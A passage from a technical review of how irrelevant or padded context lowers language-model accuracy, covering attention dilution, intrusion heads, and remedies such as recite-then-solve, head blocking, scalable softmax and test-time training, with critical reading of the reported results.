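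A limit of this kind does not show how severe the problem is at any particular length. Llama copied 97% of the MMLU questions exactly from 30,000 tokens away, which would be impossible if its attention heads selected tokens almost at random. Du, Harris and colleagues report that many heads and layers are not enough to overcome the problem, but the copying result suggests that models can at least push it back to longer inputs.

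Wu and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 long-input tasks. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversals, while tasks that required retrieving one of several similar items were relatively more prone to the opposite weakness, in which the score changes too little from one position to the next. This difference might help explain how a model can recite the evidence and still reason badly from it. However, the measure only ranks tasks against one another, so it can't show how many wrong answers either weakness causes.

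They also weakened or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, depending on the task's apparent weakness. Accuracy rose on 63% of the tasks for Qwen and 65% for Llama. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried several adjustments for each task and used the same questions to pick the best one and to report its result.

Distance alone also can't explain the results of Liu's number-lookup task, in which padding greatly lowered accuracy when masked but not at all when visible. The evidence was equally far from the question in both cases, so the empty gap left by masking must have contributed.

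### Heads that respond to irrelevant text

Interference would explain how even a few irrelevant words can lower accuracy. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tracks the logit of "Berlin" as a model completes "The capital of Germany is". A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful." before the prompt lowered the logit by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2. "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

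In this task the answer comes from what the model learned in training, so the loss can't come from a failure to find evidence in the input. Kukreja and colleagues looked for what had changed inside five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. They found that the models' internal information about the subject, Germany in the example, was practically unchanged. Attention heads that select words of the right type, such as a city, also put only about 1% of their weight on the irrelevant text, compared with 19% to 27% on a correct answer in a suitable sentence.

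The damage appeared in other heads. For each head, Kukreja and colleagues multiplied its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the correct answer, then averaged the result over many questions. They call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads. Without the irrelevant text, these heads attend to the question and to a marker at the start of the input. Adding the text shifts some of their attention to it.

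The researchers then split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the logit of the correct answer, "Berlin". That logit fell mainly because the heads passed on less information from the question itself.

That is close to dilution inside a few heads. A head that gives 40% of its weight to irrelevant text has only 60% left for everything else. The drop in support was also much smaller when Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant text with a matched filler text, so the drop may come more from the presence of extra words than from their meaning. The main difference from Liu's account is that the question loses attention here, rather than the evidence.

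Kukreja and colleagues also tested whether intrusion heads cause the loss. In each model, they chose about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of all the model's heads, and blocked their attention to the added text at the position where the model produces its answer. They chose the heads using simple factual questions and kept the same ones for four other tasks, including school arithmetic with irrelevant statements and medical questions with irrelevant abstracts. On average, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. Blocking 20 heads, some of which also attend to useful text, recovered only about 31%. The intrusion heads therefore cause a good part of the loss, at least in models of this size.

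In four of the five models, restoring the outputs of the middle-layer attention heads to what they were without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of the lost support for the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, one kind of short irrelevant text raised that support, and restoring the outputs did not reduce the loss from longer text.

Interference appears to stop growing early. The researchers tried additions of 1, 12, 50, 100 and 300 tokens, and both the loss of support and the heads' attention to the added text levelled off at about 50. It made little difference whether the text came before the question, after it or in the middle. The early levelling-off fits cases where most of the loss appears early, such as GPT-4.1's sharp drop on HotpotQA within the first 512 tokens, although researchers can't inspect that model's heads. It does not explain why some losses keep growing between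 7,500 and 30,000 tokens.

### What the controls leave standing

Masking the padding stops every head from attending to it, which removes dilution and interference but leaves the distance between the evidence and the question. Putting whitespace before both keeps them next to each other, but the heads can still attend to the spaces, so dilution remains. Llama lost about 20 points on MMLU in both experiments, so neither dilution nor distance alone can explain both losses.

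There may be two separate causes with effects of similar size, or a single cause present in both experiments. A single cause could be the distance between the question and the first token of the input, which was large in both. Many heads direct spare attention to that token, which is called an attention sink. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) links failures on long inputs to the way RoPE disrupts this sink beyond the length a model was trained on. Accuracy also fell in FLenQA when copies of the evidence left the question far from the first token. But all these inputs were well within the models' context windows or, for Mistral, just within the window, so the sink would have to weaken at shorter lengths than that paper suggests.

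None of the three explanations directly accounts for the shorter reasoning traces either. A model might check its work less because it attends less to the problem, but the experiments on traces did not measure attention.

The table shows which explanations each control removes. "Distance" is the distance between the evidence and the question. "Reduced" means the padding has little content for the intrusion heads to pick up, though they could still attend to the padding.

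| Control | Dilution | Distance | Interference | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | Remains | Remains | Remains | Large on most tasks in both small models |
| Whitespace between evidence and question | Remains | Remains | Reduced | Smaller than with essays, but still clear |
| Whitespace before both | Remains | Removed | Reduced | Clear on MMLU, uneven on other tasks |
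| Masked padding between evidence and question | Removed | Remains, with an empty gap | Removed | Clear on all four tasks |
| Visible neutral text in number lookup | Remains, but weak | Remains | Reduced | Almost none in most models |
| Copies of the evidence in FLenQA | Removed | Mostly removed, since a copy is always near the end | Removed | Some by 3,000 tokens |
| Blocking about ten intrusion heads | Remains in other heads | Remains | Removed in those heads | About 43% of the original loss |

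## What reduces the loss?

The largest measured improvement comes from having a model copy out the evidence and answer from the copy alone, but this works only if the model can find the evidence. In small models, blocking a few attention heads recovers about half of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, but it can do harm when the input also contains useful text. Sharpening attention has improved retrieval in a very small model. Briefly training a model on the input helps reliably only when the training text contains the evidence. Prompting reasoning models to make more effort, forcing them to re-check, and fine-tuning them on padded problems have had mixed results.

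### Recite, then solve

Du and colleagues split the task into two steps. The model first copies the relevant parts of the long input word for word. The researchers then put the copy and the question into a new, short input, so the model answers without seeing the padding. In one example, the question was what type of film *500 Years Later* and *Manson* both are. The model copied the two documents about these films from a long list, then used only those to answer correctly that both are documentaries.

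They tested the method on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, using essays as padding.

| Accuracy (%) by tokens of padding | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Reciting, then solving | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Reciting before answering raised Mistral's accuracy by 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens. But it also raised accuracy by 5.6 points with no padding, so part of the gain is unrelated to shortening the input. The accuracy lost between no padding and 26,250 tokens is a fairer measure. Mistral lost 35.1 points when it answered directly and 9.5 when it recited first, so reciting removed about 73% of the loss.

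The new input contains no padding, which removes dilution, distance and interference together, so the result can't show which of them caused the loss. It does show that Mistral could usually find the evidence and that most of its errors arose in using it within the long input. A useful control would keep the padding and repeat the recited evidence at the end of the long input. If accuracy recovered, the benefit would come from having the evidence close to the question rather than from shortening the input.

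It isn't clear why Mistral still lost 9.5 points. Poor copying doesn't seem to explain it, because the loss was just as large at 7,500 tokens, where Mistral copied the problems slightly better than it did without padding. Some of the remaining loss may be due to chance, since there was only one run.

Reciting helped GPT-4o much less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark. It slightly raised accuracy at most lengths but did not reduce the loss from length. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on the harder task at 32,000 tokens. On the easier task, reciting raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.2% at 4,000 tokens but made no difference at 128,000, where accuracy was 88.2% either way. On the harder task, accuracy fell by 8.0 points between those lengths without reciting and by 7.8 with it. One likely reason is that RULER surrounds the answer with other documents, so the model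 must still search a long input to choose what to copy.

If the model copies the wrong text, it cannot recover, because the new input lacks the evidence. Du and colleagues excluded open models from the RULER results because failed retrieval made those models less accurate than they were when answering directly.

Quoting from real documents can be much harder than copying a problem from the start of the input. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to quote up to eight relevant passages from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B failed to produce a valid quotation for 6.9% of the questions in LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test, and for 39.9% in LongBench-Pro, which has open-ended questions. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the same model copied nearly all the MMLU questions exactly.

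### Blocking the heads that respond to irrelevant text

Kukreja and colleagues recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy by blocking about ten intrusion heads from attending to the added text. The recovery was 57.3% and 58.5% on two sets of arithmetic problems, 48.5% on HotpotQA and 63.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. However, the detailed PubMedQA scores give a recovery of only 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

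The benefit varied with the number of added paragraphs. With eight irrelevant paragraphs added to HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and blocking the heads raised it to 47%. With four, accuracy was 44% whether or not the heads were blocked. With the heads blocked, all four models were more accurate with six added paragraphs than with four, which is hard to explain because six should do more harm.

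Some of the apparent recovery may reflect a different sample of questions. Every HotpotQA score without the block is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions, but many of the scores with the block are not. The two sets of scores may therefore come from different numbers of questions.

Blocking the heads had surprisingly little effect on the simple factual questions the researchers had used to find them. In Llama, irrelevant text lowered the logit of the correct answer by 1.45 to 1.88, and blocking ten heads raised it by only 0.009 to 0.015, less than 1% of the drop. Such small changes may add up over a long answer, but no one has shown that they do. The recovery on the other tasks is good evidence that these heads matter, but it is less clear that they do harm in the way the factual questions suggested.

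When the added text was just a sentence that gave the answer, such as "Germany's capital city is Berlin," blocking a larger set of 20 intrusion heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.7% to 2.4%, depending on the model. Blocking heads that specialise in fetching answers from the input lowered it by 7% to 17%.

The drawback matters more when useful and irrelevant text appear together, as they do in most real inputs. With such mixed text, blocking the 20 heads from everything added made the correct answer less likely in three of five models. In another case, adding one medical abstract happened to raise Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and blocking ten heads lowered it to 57%. The researchers also tried blocking only the irrelevant part, which required marking where it began and ended.

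Another intervention recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. At each step of the answer, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This is not a practical remedy, because anyone who can do it already has the clean input and could use that instead. In Llama, they replaced the state at layer 30 of 32, where the model has mostly chosen the next word, so a recovery close to 100% is little evidence of where the damage began.

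### Sharpening attention as the input grows

If dilution causes the loss, attention needs to favour the highest scores more strongly as the input gets longer. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, did this by multiplying every attention score by s log n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a number that each head learns. For evidence with a lead of g points over N other items, this turns the e⁻ᵍ in the formula for attention share into n⁻ˢᵍ:

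1 / (1 + N n⁻ˢᵍ).

For example, with a lead of 5 points and s = 0.43, the share without sharpening is 60% among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. With sharpening, it is above 99% in all three cases. The sharpened share approaches 100% as the input grows, as long as the lead exceeds 1/s, which is about 2.3 points here.

Nakanishi based the logarithmic multiplier on an earlier experiment in which a model learned a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

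The main experiment compared language models with 162 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. The models had to find a seven-digit number in sentences such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422." The ordinary model failed beyond short inputs, while the model with sharpening was still reasonably accurate at about 10 times the training length. In an input of 8,000 tokens, every attention head in the ordinary model gave the number almost no weight. Nakanishi shows the accuracies as a colour map, so the exact gain is hard to determine.

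This result supports dilution as a cause of retrieval failure, but the test differs from most tests where larger models lose accuracy. It used inputs far longer than the training texts, whereas Llama and GPT-4.1 lost accuracy well within their context windows. Nakanishi also raised the RoPE base 50-fold after training, without further training. That change hurt the ordinary model even on short texts, so some of the other model's advantage may come from being less affected by it. The experiment did not test reasoning.

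A model that began sharpening attention only after training retrieved the number more often than the ordinary model, but much less often than one that had used sharpening throughout training. Switching for the last eighth of training was only slightly better than switching afterward. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that accuracy fell when they sharpened attention by a fixed amount in a trained Llama model.

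Too much sharpening causes a different problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, studied a simplified attention layer in which every token has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. They multiplied the scores by γ log n and proved that the behaviour changes abruptly at

γ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

Below this threshold, attention spreads almost evenly and the tokens' representations become more alike. Above it, each token attends almost only to itself and gets no information from the others. If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. In the simplest version of the model, one layer then raises the similarity between tokens from 0.5 to 1 below the threshold and to 0.8 at the threshold, but doesn't change it above the threshold.

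*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also analyses behaviour around a logarithmic threshold, but how fast the threshold grows depends on the assumptions. Chen and colleagues show that it grows only with the square root of log n if the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Their proofs explain why sharpening should depend on length, but they did not measure accuracy on any task. They also list YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and Qwen among the designs that already use this kind of sharpening. Later Qwen models still lose accuracy on long inputs, though they may not use the same version.

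Sharpening also fails when a convincing rival answer scores above the evidence, because it magnifies existing score differences and gives the rival even more weight. Hard distractors that score slightly below the evidence remain a problem too. If the evidence leads by only 1 point and s = 0.43, its share of the weight falls from about 7% among 100 such items to 2% among 1,000.

### Training on the input before answering

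Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for one input, then discards the changes after the model answers. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* introduced qTTT, a version that needs less computation. The model processes the input once and stores the keys and the information attached to them. qTTT then trains the model to predict the next token in random 128-token passages of the input, changing only the weights that produce the queries. The standard 32 rounds of training take about as much computation as generating 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

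qTTT is meant to widen the gap in attention between the evidence and everything else by improving the queries. The paper proves that a small training step moves a query towards the evidence's key and away from the average of the keys it currently attends to. But the proof assumes that the training directly rewards attention to the evidence. qTTT instead rewards predicting the next word in random passages, most of which contain no evidence, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement.

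Two of the tests lengthened the input around a fixed target. Qwen3 models had to find a faulty line among 5 to 10,000 lines of code in one test, and one error among 25 to 500 bank transactions in the other. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew, and extra reasoning helped mostly on the shorter ones. qTTT raised accuracy across the tested lengths and preserved more attention to the target. The results appear only as curves, and the added text was not true padding, because every extra transaction could have contained the error and so added arithmetic to check.

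On ordinary long documents, qTTT raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 points on parts of the LongBench-v2 benchmark and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls. Zhu and colleagues later found much smaller and less consistent effects from qTTT. They also tested a self-guided version, in which the model picks out relevant passages, trains on them, and answers from the full input. The table compares both methods with LongLLMLingua, which uses the question to compress the input to 4,096 tokens.

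| Model and test | Input length | Full input | qTTT | Self-guided training | Compressed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, LongBench-v2 | Under 64,000 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, LongBench-v2 | 64,000–128,000 | 30.7 | 34.0 | 35.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, LongBench-Pro | Under 64,000 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, LongBench-Pro | 64,000–128,000 | 41.6 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 30.3 |
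| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-v2 | Under 64,000 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-v2 | 64,000–128,000 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-Pro | Under 64,000 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench-Pro | 64,000–128,000 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |

The effect of qTTT ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 3.3. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues used a version of Qwen that already reasons at length, which may leave less for qTTT to improve. Self-guided training helped in all eight cases, but by only 0.4 to 4.6 points. Llama's results on the longer LongBench-v2 inputs are weak evidence, because guessing among the four options would score 25%.

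In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen scored 40.4% on LongBench-v2 without training, 38.9% after training on random passages, and 45.9% after training on a similar amount of text selected by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 knew the correct answers when it chose the passages, so the method would probably score lower in practice. Still, the benefit evidently depends on which passages the model trains on, since training on random ones did not help.

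These results are consistent with dilution, and in the examples Zhu and colleagues examined, attention to the selected passages rose after training. But neither benchmark has an unpadded version of its questions, so the gains don't measure how much of the loss from length the training removed. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would do even better by answering from the selected passages alone, as in recite-then-solve.

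### Filtering, summarising and starting afresh

Filtering removes some text and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. It works well when the researchers already know what to keep, as they did on BABILong and in Chroma's conversation test.

A filter that has to find the relevant parts itself can lower accuracy more than the long input does. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, compression lowered the score in five of eight cases, by as much as 20.1 points. In the other three, which all had inputs of more than 64,000 tokens, it raised the score by at most 1.6 points. Cutting such an input to 4,096 tokens removes at least 94% of it, and many of these questions may depend on more text than that. A less severe filter would keep more of the evidence but also more hard distractors, and the first few of those cause much of the loss in accuracy.

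Summarising replaces the original text with a shorter version, which can combine facts from different places but can also distort or omit them. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the summaries that kept accuracy high had been verified, so the result does not show that a model's unchecked summaries would work as well. Agents also often have to summarise before they know which details a later step will need.

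Restarting the conversation removes all the history except what the user or the model carries over. Recite-then-solve is a restart that carries over only the evidence. Its gain on Mistral was 31.2 points, far larger than any gain from compression in the table. The comparison favours the restart, though, because each arithmetic problem was a single block at the start of the input, while LongBench questions draw on real documents.

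A restart can also carry an old mistake into the new input. Breunig describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing the original *Pokémon Red*, spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard. Only the 2004 remake requires tea, while the guard in the original wants lemonade. If the model's notes for the next session said to look for tea, a shorter input would not correct the mistake.

All these remedies rely on the user, a filter, the model or the attention scores to separate relevant text from the rest. This is easy with neutral padding, since a simple program can delete 30,000 blank spaces. The effect of length alone should therefore be the easiest part of the loss to avoid. Separating relevant text is hardest with rival answers and hard distractors, and a model that could reliably pick out the evidence among them would need a remedy much less.
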